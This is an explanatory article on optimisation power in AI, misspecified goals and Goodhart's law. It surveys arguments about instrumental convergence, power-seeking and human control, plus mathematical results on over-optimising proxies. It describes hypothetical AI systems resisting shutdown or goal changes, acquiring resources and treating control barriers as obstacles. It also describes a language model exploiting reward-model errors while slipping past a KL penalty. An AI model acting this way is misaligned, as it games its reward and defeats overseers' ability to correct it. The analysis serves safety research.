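# Powerful optimisation in AI: its benefits, its hazards, and the distance between narrow and general intelligence

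## Optimisation, goals, and narrow and general systems: the basic concepts

An optimisation process is anything, with or without a mind, that reliably steers towards outcomes that rank highly under some goal. Examples include natural selection, a chess program, an engineer designing a bridge, and the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training. In artificial intelligence (AI), the concept separates how effectively a system reaches a goal from whether anyone should want that goal reached, a distinction the word "intelligent" tends to blur. The same effectiveness can bring great benefit or great harm, depending on the goal. AI systems also differ in range. A chess program only plays chess, while the language models behind today's chatbots write code, translate and answer medical questions. Researchers dispute whether these broader systems now match humans in general ability.

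### Hitting a small target

Later attempts to define optimisation mostly build on, or argue with, *Optimization* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI. It starts with a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10²⁹ atoms. Almost every way of arranging those atoms gives something other than a car, and even shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always make the car worse. So the designers hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possible arrangements. The Corolla is optimised but not optimal, since faster and safer designs exist.

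To turn this into a number, one takes the possible outcomes, ranks them by the goal, and notes which outcome the process reached. Then

optimisation power = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ number of possible outcomes)

and the unit is the bit. Take a lock with a million settings, exactly one of which opens it. Finding that setting means landing in one millionth of the space, and −log₂(1/1,000,000) is about 20 bits. If the owner would be equally happy with any of the best thousand settings, the share is one in a thousand and the result is about 10 bits. Halving the number of bits made the target a thousand times easier to hit by luck, because every additional bit cuts the remaining share of outcomes in half.

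The words "at least as good" matter when outcomes tie. In Altair's draft *Introduction to optimization* (2023), someone flips three coins and wants as many heads as possible. Three heads scores 3 bits, but two heads scores only 1, because four of the eight equally likely sequences have two heads or more.

Nothing in the formula requires a mind. Natural selection is not random in which chance mutations it keeps, and over a few billion years these add up to a rabbit, which no random shuffling of molecules would produce. The process has no explicit target, and the ranking is implicit in which genes leave more copies. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does have an explicit target, and Yudkowsky points out that an observer can predict its win far more easily than its moves. An engineer also has a goal in mind, but rarely works alone. A nuclear power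 station takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew. For that reason, Yudkowsky prefers the term "process" to "optimiser".

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so a powerful optimiser is intelligent only if it is also efficient and works across domains. Natural selection works across very different domains, from wings to immune systems, but it takes millions of species and vast stretches of time, so Yudkowsky calls it stupid by human standards. Deep Blue was a powerful optimiser only in chess. Other definitions emphasise one requirement or the other. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) quotes Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", and Ray Kurzweil, who defines it as the best use of limited resources.

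### Objections to the measure

The number of bits depends on how one counts. If the factory ships half its locks already set to the combination that opens them, the chance of finding the lock open is one in two, and opening it counts as 1 bit of optimisation instead of 20. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore replaces the plain count with a default probability, which is the chance of a result this good if nobody had acted, or if the agent had taken some standard action. This is an improvement, but somebody still has to choose the default. Altair gives the example of a rocket programmed to bring samples home from another planet. The number of bits changes depending on whether one treats every place between the two planets as equally likely by default, or only the orbits that the fuel allows. Altair accepts that often no choice is objectively correct.

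A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave the example of two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the first scores vastly higher. That seems right, so the measure should not be read as a measure of difficulty.

The formula also leaves out time, memory and energy. One reader of the original essay observed that this usually makes exhaustive search, or trying everything, the best algorithm. *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, contains the reply that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and the time available. Someone who tries one lock setting per second needs up to eleven and a half days to open the lock. If the guard returns in ten minutes, the same person can try only 600 settings and has less than one chance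 in a thousand of getting in. This answers the objection, but it means that one can no longer speak of the optimisation power of an algorithm by itself. Yudkowsky instead accounts for efficiency separately, by dividing optimisation power by the resources used.

The same discussion compares finding a number that, added to 17, gives 40 with finding a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a long logical formula. The two problems can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, which means both solutions count as the same number of bits of optimisation. Yet a pocket calculator solves the addition at once, whereas the logical problem can be too hard for very large computers.

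The formula also takes the ranking as given. If thirty coin flips produce a jumbled sequence, an observer can always claim afterwards that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in a 2008 comment, and *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, lists it among the difficult cases. Yudkowsky's answer is to infer the ranking from part of the evidence and test it on the rest. Attributing a goal is justified if it helps to predict outcomes the observer has not yet seen and no simpler mechanical description predicts them as well. There is no need to attribute a goal to a coin that always lands heads, since "it always lands heads" predicts just as much. This test works well enough for chess programs, but less well for systems whose behaviour changes from one setting to the next, where an observer may have little stable evidence to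 work from.

A ranking also doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose one machine gives an even chance of the best and the third-best outcome, and another gives a nine-in-ten chance of the second-best and otherwise the fourth-best. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that a ranking alone is not enough to choose between such gambles. That requires numerical values, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* found no satisfactory way to include them. Its attempt measured each outcome's value relative to the worst one, so adding an impossible catastrophe to the list could make the score arbitrarily low. The missing values matter for any argument about benefit or harm. If half of all outcomes are already worth at least 99% of the maximum, one bit of optimisation secures that 99%, and another hundred bits can add at most 1%.

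This measure of optimisation is not a general yardstick. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate it exactly for most real problems, and kept it as an ideal against which to judge cruder measures. It does give usable numbers when people have fixed the ranking and the default in advance. For example, someone who generates a thousand drafts at random and keeps the highest-scoring one has applied about 10 bits of selection by that score, even if the score is a poor measure of quality.

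Some researchers don't use improbability as the test. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that moves predictably towards a small set of configurations from many starting points, even when something disturbs it along the way. A ball rolling into a valley meets this definition. A narrower usage reserves "optimiser" for a system that internally searches through options and scores them against an explicit objective, which excludes both the ball and natural selection. The term "optimization power" also has more than one meaning. Dovetail's *Optimization* uses it for optimisation per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, while Yudkowsky uses it for the total.

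### True goals and proxies

The true goal is what the designers of a system, or the people it affects, actually want. This is hard to write down, so designers give the system a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in. For example, a video site that wants satisfied viewers may count minutes watched. A proxy that ranks some outcomes differently from the true goal is called a misspecified goal. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

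*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two trains approach a junction and an AI agent controls the two switches. The humans want both trains to go straight. If either train turns, there is a delay, and if both turn, they crash. The agent's scores agree with the humans' in three of the four cases and are badly wrong in the fourth.

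To show what happens next, one needs a model of an optimiser whose strength can vary. Cross and colleagues define one as a rule that takes starting probabilities, a score for every state of the world and a level of power *k*, and returns new probabilities. At *k* = 0 nothing changes. As *k* rises the expected score never falls, and as *k* grows without limit nearly all the probability ends up on states that score close to the maximum. Here *k* is a dial setting and does not count bits. One rule that meets the definition, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies each state's starting probability by *e* raised to the power (*k* × score) and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If all four states of the junction start out equally likely, setting *k* = 10 gives these probabilities:

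| State of the junction | Value to the humans | Agent's score | Probability when steering by the humans' values | Probability when steering by the agent's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 87.6% | 25.9% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 11.8% | 3.5% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.01% | 70.4% |

Without optimisation, the chance of a crash was 25%. The error is in only one entry, but the agent scores that entry highest.

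### How training supplies a goal

Programmers usually train a modern AI system rather than typing a table of scores into it. The system is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In the simplest case, a loss function measures how wrong the network's output is, for instance how badly it predicted the next word of a text. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this a huge number of times. The loss function acts as a ranking in which lower loss is better.

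Reinforcement learning instead uses a reward, where higher is better. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule assigns the attempt a reward, and training changes the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A short program can score a chess game or a programming exercise by checking whether the game was won or the code passes its tests, but it can't judge advice to someone grieving a parent's death.

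For work like that, developers collect ratings from people who read two or more answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. In the standard arrangement, a second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answers people will like, and developers then train the language model to score well with the reward model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Cross and colleagues describe the rankings as a "partial encoding of human values", and the encoding loses something at each stage. Developers want answers that are true and useful, but raters choose answers that look true and useful in the time they have. The reward model then approximates the raters' choices, least reliably for answers unlike any they saw.

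Optimisation pressure is how hard a system is pushed to raise its score on a given measure. More rounds of training increase it, and so does generating many answers and keeping only the best-scoring one. The pressure acts on the measure, which is a proxy for what people wanted, because the training procedure uses no other information about what they wanted.

Gradient descent is an optimisation process that acts on a network's parameters. Knowing the reward used in training is not enough to tell whether the finished network also steers towards a goal when people use it, or what that goal is. A network that earned high rewards for polite answers may have become considerate, or may have learned which phrases raters like, and the two can behave identically until they receive an unusual request.

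### Narrow and general systems

A narrow system is built or trained for a single task or a small family of tasks. Deep Blue, which was built to play chess, is the standard example. A general system handles many unrelated kinds of task, including some that nobody built it for. Today's large language models are general in this sense, although much of their training consists of predicting the next word, which sounds like a narrow task. A system's range therefore has to be judged by what it can do rather than by how its training is described.

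Range and power vary independently. A pocket calculator is better than any human at long division but can do little besides arithmetic, while a ten-year-old child can do a wide range of things, most of them only moderately well. Range is also a matter of degree, and no system, including a human, does well in every environment. A model that writes both legal contracts and software may still be unable to fold a shirt. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, but researchers disagree about how wide a system's range must be to qualify.

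A system's range also affects the consequences of a misspecified goal. A chess program with a faulty scoring rule plays bad chess, because it can only output legal moves. An agent that can browse the web, run code and spend money can affect far more outcomes, and its designers will have considered a much smaller share of them.

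## The argument that the same power brings benefit and danger

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) gave an early version of the argument that machines can be effective and dangerous for the same reason. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. The best chess programs of the time played like fair amateurs, but a checkers program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Wiener concluded that such machines were no longer completely under their makers' control. He argued that if people can't step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

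Later writers added to this argument. No single version is standard, but most of them rely on some form of these five claims:

1. A weak optimiser can do little good and little harm, while a strong one can bring about outcomes that would almost never happen by chance.
2. How well a system reaches its goal does not settle what the goal is.
3. The goals that people can write down, or train into a system, leave out things they value.
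4. Many different goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.
5. People may not notice or correct a wrong goal before it does serious harm.

Claims 1 and 2 are enough to show that the same power can bring benefit or danger, but they give no reason to expect one more than the other. The case for expecting harm also depends on the remaining claims, and most of the disagreement is about those. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept the whole argument, and the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their conclusion.

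### How power changes the stakes

Good outcomes are usually rare. Almost no arrangement of molecules is a working medicine, so finding one takes a lot of optimisation. A weak optimiser could not eradicate diseases or reduce the long-term risk from nuclear weapons, but Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, hoped that an AI smarter than humans could help with both.

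Causing harm takes less optimisation than producing benefits. Designing a car takes a great deal of optimisation, for example, but breaking one takes hardly any. Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsellable bottles, before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. The machine only has to be fast and unsupervised to cause this harm, not clever.

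The claim about weak optimisers is therefore too simple, since even a weak one can do great harm if someone connects it to something dangerous. More power makes the harm harder to prevent. Yudkowsky (2008), in the book chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", describes a friend driving a passenger to the airport through a city the passenger doesn't know. Like someone watching Deep Blue, the passenger can predict the result but not the moves that lead to it. A good driver finds another route when a road is blocked, which helps the passenger if the destination is right but makes the car harder to stop if it is wrong.

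Yudkowsky's "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" argues that people who underestimate intelligence underestimate its possible benefits as well as its dangers, and that AI might be humanity's best hope of surviving other global risks. On that view, not building AI also carries a risk.

### From "could" to "will"

The same chapter describes a mistake that Yudkowsky calls the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, which is to assume that a superintelligence (a mind far beyond any human's) will do something because it could, without considering whether it would want to. For example, someone might reason that because a more intelligent baker can make a bigger cheesecake, and a superintelligence could make one the size of a city, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes.

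People who predict doom often mistakenly reason that a sufficiently powerful AI could wipe out humanity, so it will. People who predict utopia make the same mistake when they reason that such an AI could develop medicines that save millions of lives, so building one will save them. Yudkowsky's third example is the argument that AI could do every job better than people, so it will take all the jobs and leave people to starve or watch television. In each case, people assume without saying so that the AI would decide to act this way.

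The same fallacy underlies a common claim that safe AI is impossible because an intelligent system could rewrite its own code and drop any constraint. Being able to change its goals doesn't give the system a reason to do so. Yudkowsky says he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he doesn't want people to die.

Because of this gap, the argument needs some evidence about motive, though its conclusion could still be true. An optimist can answer that companies will train AI to develop medicines because patients will pay for them, which is a reason to expect new medicines but not a guarantee. A pessimist needs a reason beyond an AI's intelligence to expect it to act against people.

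Intelligence alone is no reason to expect kindness either. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. He imagines an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is as useful for counting sand as for curing malaria.

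Bostrom argues that a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to fully grasp moral truths, even if those truths motivate everyone who does grasp them. This is his reply to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and such a man could be an excellent planner even though he may be irrational.

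Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis, such as that a very simple system may not have room for a very complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. A more important limit is that the thesis is only about which goals are possible, and some possible goals are more likely than others. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, mentions the worry that a system trained for a particular task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random from every conceivable goal. So the thesis removes one reason for reassurance, but it does not show that AI systems will have bad goals, because their goals depend on how people choose and train the systems.

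### What people leave out

Wiener's most alarming example is a machine that learns when to push the button in a nuclear war. Its designers can't train it on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. However careful they are, they have to use a war game as a proxy, and the game needs rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may find a policy that wins the game but would destroy the country in a real war.

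Instead of writing goals down, designers could let the system learn what people value. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested building machines that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then giving more powerful machines the goal of producing it. Yudkowsky objected that a network trained to recognise smiling faces might score a microscopic picture of a smile just as highly, and that a superintelligence pursuing high scores could fill the galaxy with such pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one particular kind of neural network. Hibbard has a point, since the example depends on a crude classifier. Today's language models can easily explain why a drawing of a smile is not a happy person.

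This answers much of the worry, but a system can know what people value without being guided by it, just as a confidence trickster can understand a victim's hopes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes a later argument by Yudkowsky that beliefs and goals don't get corrected in the same way. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and reality "hits back". But a goal that produces good behaviour in every test isn't corrected, even if it would produce terrible behaviour elsewhere. One reply is that developers can correct goals too, by penalising bad behaviour directly and continuing to check a wider range of cases. They still can't correct behaviour that they don't think to check or can't judge.

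People who worry about AI have themselves long favoured some form of learned values. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that an AI might learn human values by looking at people and asking them questions, because those values are too complicated for anyone to list. They also warned against fixing the values permanently, since an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

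Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, developed this into a general proposal. In a newspaper article, Russell (2019) called the usual way of building AI a mistake because it is safe only if people write down their objectives "completely and correctly". *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the alternative from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from human behaviour.

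Uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the people it serves and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If it asks first and the people veto the plan whenever it is bad, the average rises to 6. The advantage of asking disappears once the machine is certain, and shrinks if the people can't tell a good plan from a bad one.

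A learned goal is unlikely to match the true goal perfectly, and the harm from a small mismatch depends on where it places an outcome in the agent's ranking. In the railway junction example, a single wrong score put a crash at the top of the ranking and so made it the most likely result. Scoring the crash at 0.2 instead of 0 would also have been a mistake, but at the same setting the chance of a crash would have stayed below 0.1%. Errors near the bottom of a ranking are mostly harmless, because a strong optimiser avoids those outcomes anyway.

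Yudkowsky expects the harmful kind of error because human value is fragile. For example, an AI that respected every human value except the dislike of boredom might make people repeat one perfect experience for ever. Carlsmith puts the general argument roughly as follows. A slightly wrong goal may agree with the true one over a limited range of outcomes. A stronger optimiser searches far beyond that range, where the two goals may not agree at all. The best outcome according to the wrong goal might then be no better than a random one, judged by the true goal.

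Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, since it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of small difference. Deleting a whole value, such as the dislike of boredom, is quite different from getting every value slightly wrong.

### Would human goals pass the same test?

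People's goals also differ. Carlsmith asks whether the fragility argument, if it works at all, would count against most humans as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future in which people have wonderful experiences inside a simulation, which Yudkowsky counts as a disaster. Two people who both want to maximise pleasure may define it slightly differently. Two egoists, Bob and Sally, each want good things only for themselves. If every small difference becomes disastrous under strong optimisation, each person should regard almost everyone else's ideal future as worthless, and should even distrust their own future self, because reading a book or falling in love changes people a little.

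One reply is that humans have similar brains and bodies, and would come to agree if they thought about their values for long enough. Carlsmith considers this a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence. Another is that selfish desires saturate, so people who have enough for themselves start to care more about everyone else. But developers might then be able to build AI systems whose desires also saturate. Carlsmith thinks many humans would produce a future far better than a worthless one, which suggests that goals don't need to match exactly.

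Humans have also never faced anyone who could rearrange the whole universe to suit one set of goals. People with conflicting goals often live together because they can resist each other. The comparison therefore leaves two ways to avoid disaster: getting the goals nearly right, and keeping any single optimiser from becoming so powerful. Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky as assuming that some optimiser will become that powerful unless civilisation collapses or people coordinate very actively to prevent it.

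### Steps that serve many goals

If almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek power, the pessimist has the motive that was missing from the cheesecake argument. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that almost all advanced systems would protect themselves, protect their goals from modification and acquire resources. A talk on the paper, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would play no more chess if someone switched it off, and less if someone changed its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. Matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, including chess, and the robot's goal gives it no reason to care who owned them. Yudkowsky and colleagues likewise attributed the danger to indifference rather than malice, since humans need scarce resources that an AI could use for something else.

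Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom again allows that there are exceptions, since an agent might change its own goals to win the trust of others, and software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy.

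The argument applies to agents that choose their actions to achieve a goal, and training with a reward need not produce such an agent. The trained network may instead have habits that vary with context, and then extra resources would serve no single aim. But customers want systems that can carry out long projects, which requires sticking to an aim and working around obstacles. Soares, whom Carlsmith also quotes, expects the first artificial minds to be a mess with no clearly separate goal, and sees the danger in how such a mind would resolve its internal conflicts over time. Carlsmith responds that human minds are a mess too, and they also try to resolve their conflicts, so this alone can't explain why AI would turn out worse.

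Gallow argues that, even for agents with definite goals, Bostrom's thesis conflates what is valuable to have with what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow won't try to become one because it would take too much time and might not work. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to hoard resources first, because that would delay the delivery. Inferring that an AI will seek power because power would be useful is a subtler form of the step from "could" to "will".

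Gallow tests the thesis with decision theory, which scores each act by averaging the values of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown. In one version, the value the agent places on each possible result is an independent random draw from the same bell curve. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. Among three or more, it is more likely to prefer an act with a predictable result, because averaging over a gamble's possible results evens out the highs and lows, making the gamble less likely to score highest.

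Suppose two of the three acts each have a guaranteed result and the third is a coin toss between two other results. Under these assumptions, the agent is mildly biased against the coin toss, with about a 30% chance of choosing it and about a 35% chance of choosing each of the other acts. Even if the gamble had a huge number of possible results, the chance of choosing it would not fall below 25%.

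Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. Seizing power may bring more choices, which counts in its favour, but it may also make the future less predictable, which counts against it. When critics asked which would matter more in a particular decision, Gallow had no idea. Other philosophers doubt even the tendency to keep one's goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be perfectly good at choosing means to its ends without preserving those ends.

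Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies that the thesis still contains some truth. Tarsney treats power as the range of results, and of gambles over results, that an agent could bring about from a given position. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose it as the other.

Many positions, however, can't be compared in this way. Suppose there are four possible results. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one to 1 in 2, leaving the others at 1 in 6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster prefers A, where it can do so for certain. An agent that only wants one prize prefers B, where its chance of getting the prize is 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 3. Without some information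 about the agent's goals, nobody can say which position it is more likely to choose.

The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any result with near certainty. Such power would be useful for almost any goal, so Tarsney expects most agents to seek it unless they already have excellent prospects or would have to give up a great deal to try. The thesis may predict little in a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest can't hope for anything close to such power. Tarsney adds that the exact probability hardly matters for a risk this serious, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

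These results assume ignorance about what the agent wants, but developers know something about this. Training might make a system less inclined to seek power than a randomly chosen agent, or more inclined, for instance if developers reward success in competitive tasks. Wanting power is also very different from wanting to destroy everyone else. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which may seek power without destroying every rival, partly because they may care at least a little about people who live elsewhere.

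### Whether people stay in control

An AI system with a harmful plan also needs the means to carry it out. The chess robot can't copy itself to other machines without a network connection, even if doing so would let it play more chess. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base an objection on this point in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), arguing that a system's power depends on what people let it control. A company can, for example, require human approval for payments or refuse to give any one system access to everything.

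Wiener argued that the ability to stop a machine is no use to people who don't know that they need to stop it. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because the body sends no signals about its position. Someone with a working off switch has much the same problem if the machine acts too fast for them to follow. Wiener also doubted that a machine could be both completely obedient and completely intelligent. People want a system clever enough to act without them, and every permission they withhold makes it less useful, so they have a reason to keep granting more.

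Russell thinks the world avoided serious harm from badly chosen objectives for so long only because AI was not especially smart and mostly stayed in the lab. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since limited access did limit the harm. But it also means the world avoided this harm under conditions that no longer hold.

Omohundro is more pessimistic about restrictions and expects an intelligent system to treat any barrier to improving itself as a problem to solve. This assumes the system has a goal that the barrier obstructs and can get past the barrier. Developers can test for both, but they have to repeat the tests as systems become more capable, because a barrier that holds against one system may fail against a more capable one.

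## Mathematical results on pursuing an imperfect goal

The claim that a slightly wrong goal becomes disastrous under strong optimisation needs an explanation of when and why the proxy diverges from the true goal, and several mathematical models offer one. In some, optimising the proxy harder always improves the true outcome. In others, the gains stop growing or are eventually lost entirely, and in a few the outcome gets worse without limit. The result depends mostly on how often the proxy is very wrong and on whether its largest errors are about bad options.

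### Errors unrelated to the true goal

The simplest model treats the proxy as the true goal plus an error. Suppose a company hires by test score, and each applicant's score is ability plus luck. Ability and luck are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Applicants who score 4 then have an average ability of 2. A score of 4 could also come from an ability of 4 and luck of 0, or from an ability of 0 and luck of 4, but both are less likely than an even split. At every score, applicants' average ability is half the score, so raising the pass mark always raises the average ability of the people hired.

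Each improvement requires more selection than the last. About one applicant in 430 scores 4 or more, which is roughly 9 bits of selection. Only one in 130 million scores 8 or more, which is about 27 bits, and those applicants have an average ability of just over 4.

The result changes if luck is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Wealth is heavy-tailed, for example, while adult height is light-tailed. Suppose the chance of having luck of at least *x* is 1/*x*³, for any *x* above 1. Someone with an ability of 2 has a 1 in 8 chance of reaching a pass mark of 4, because they need luck of at least 2. Someone with an ability of 0 needs luck of at least 4 and has a 1 in 64 chance, so the abler person is eight times as likely to pass. At a pass mark of 1,000, the abler person needs luck of at least 998 instead of 1,000, and is only 0.6%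 more likely to pass. Nearly everyone who passes does so through luck, and their average ability is barely higher than that of all applicants.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the error is independent of the true goal and heavy-tailed, and the goal's own tail is sufficiently lighter, then extreme selection brings the average true value back to what it was without selection. If instead the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential curve and the goal has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit.

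In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked through several combinations of goal and error. They measured pressure by the fraction of options that survive selection. A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution like the one for luck above.

| True goal | Independent error | Average true result as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
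| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | Keeps rising, and the proxy becomes a better guide |

In the exponential case, the result stays level because each step up in the pass mark cuts everyone's chances of passing by the same factor, so the mix of people who pass doesn't change. With an average error of 0.1, the true result levels off at about 0.9 out of 1. In the last row, a few options are far better than the rest and the proxy is never wrong by that much, so searching hard is the right thing to do.

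The third row is a case of over-optimisation because, beyond the peak, a higher proxy score goes with a lower true result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive from it a rough rule for how selective one can safely be. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, which most people would consider excellent, selecting more narrowly than roughly the top half (about one bit of selection) can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

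These alarming figures depend on the shapes of the distributions. In another of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law but with a thinner tail than the error's, trouble starts only at about 22 bits, or one option in four million. With normal distributions it never starts. So nobody can tell from a correlation measured on ordinary options how strongly they can optimise before trouble starts.

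### Whether reward models have heavy tails

Heavy tails would also undermine a common safeguard. Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually penalise the language model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the earlier and current versions give to each answer. They hope the reward model is accurate for familiar answers, which would make staying close to them safe.

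Kwa and colleagues showed how penalising a model for diverging from the original can fail. Suppose the original model gives one bizarre answer with a probability of one in a trillion, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer at a million. A new version that gives the bizarre answer once in 100,000 replies, and otherwise behaves as before, scores 10 points higher on average, though its answers are no better. It diverges from the original by only about 0.0002 bits, so the penalty is almost zero.

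The trick works only if such answers exist and are not too improbable, so Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models. The scores that one of these models gave to 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normal. Scores for random strings of text were less clearly normal in one case. The researchers also searched directly for text with an extreme score. Using the best text they found in 1% of replies would have raised the average score by only about 0.03, a very small gain for a divergence of about 19 bits.

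This is mildly reassuring, but the models were small by today's standards, and the test measured the tails of the scores, which are only indirect evidence about the tails of the errors. Capping the reward would rule out this failure, because no answer could then receive a reward of a million.

### Errors related to the true goal

If a proxy's errors are independent of the true goal, selecting the options that score highest can waste effort, but the selected options can't be worse on average than the unselected ones. A better option needs a smaller error in its favour to reach a given score, so it is at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. A proxy can therefore do worse than random choice only if its errors are related to the true goal.

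Being related is not enough by itself. When the goal and the error are both normal with mean zero, the average true result at a proxy score of *m* is

*m* × (*a* + *c*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use the same ratio for the limit of extreme selection. With variances of 1 and no covariance it gives the half from the hiring example. The formula describes a straight line, so a normal proxy that helps at the start goes on helping. If the line slopes downwards, the proxy was bad from the beginning and a small trial would reveal it.

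A proxy that looks good and then does serious harm has to be more lopsided. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed one whose error averages zero and has the same variance for every option, good or bad, so someone who checked it for bias on ordinary options would find none. But the error has a thicker tail for worse options. Extreme scores therefore come mostly from terrible options, and the average true result falls without limit as selection tightens.

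Majka and El-Mhamdi found an exception to the pattern that light-tailed errors are safe and heavy-tailed errors are dangerous. In their example, the goal's value is always positive, and large errors occur when it is small. As the required proxy score rises, the average true result falls towards zero, and it falls faster when the error's tail is thinner. In one setting, raising the required score tenfold cuts the true result roughly a hundredfold.

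A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggests how such a relationship might arise. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen, and the test used to choose the algorithm underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the test score and the true score had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting had a true score of 56,539, while the setting with the highest test score had a true score of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive, not compelling, which seems right, since they chose how much the test underestimates the drift.

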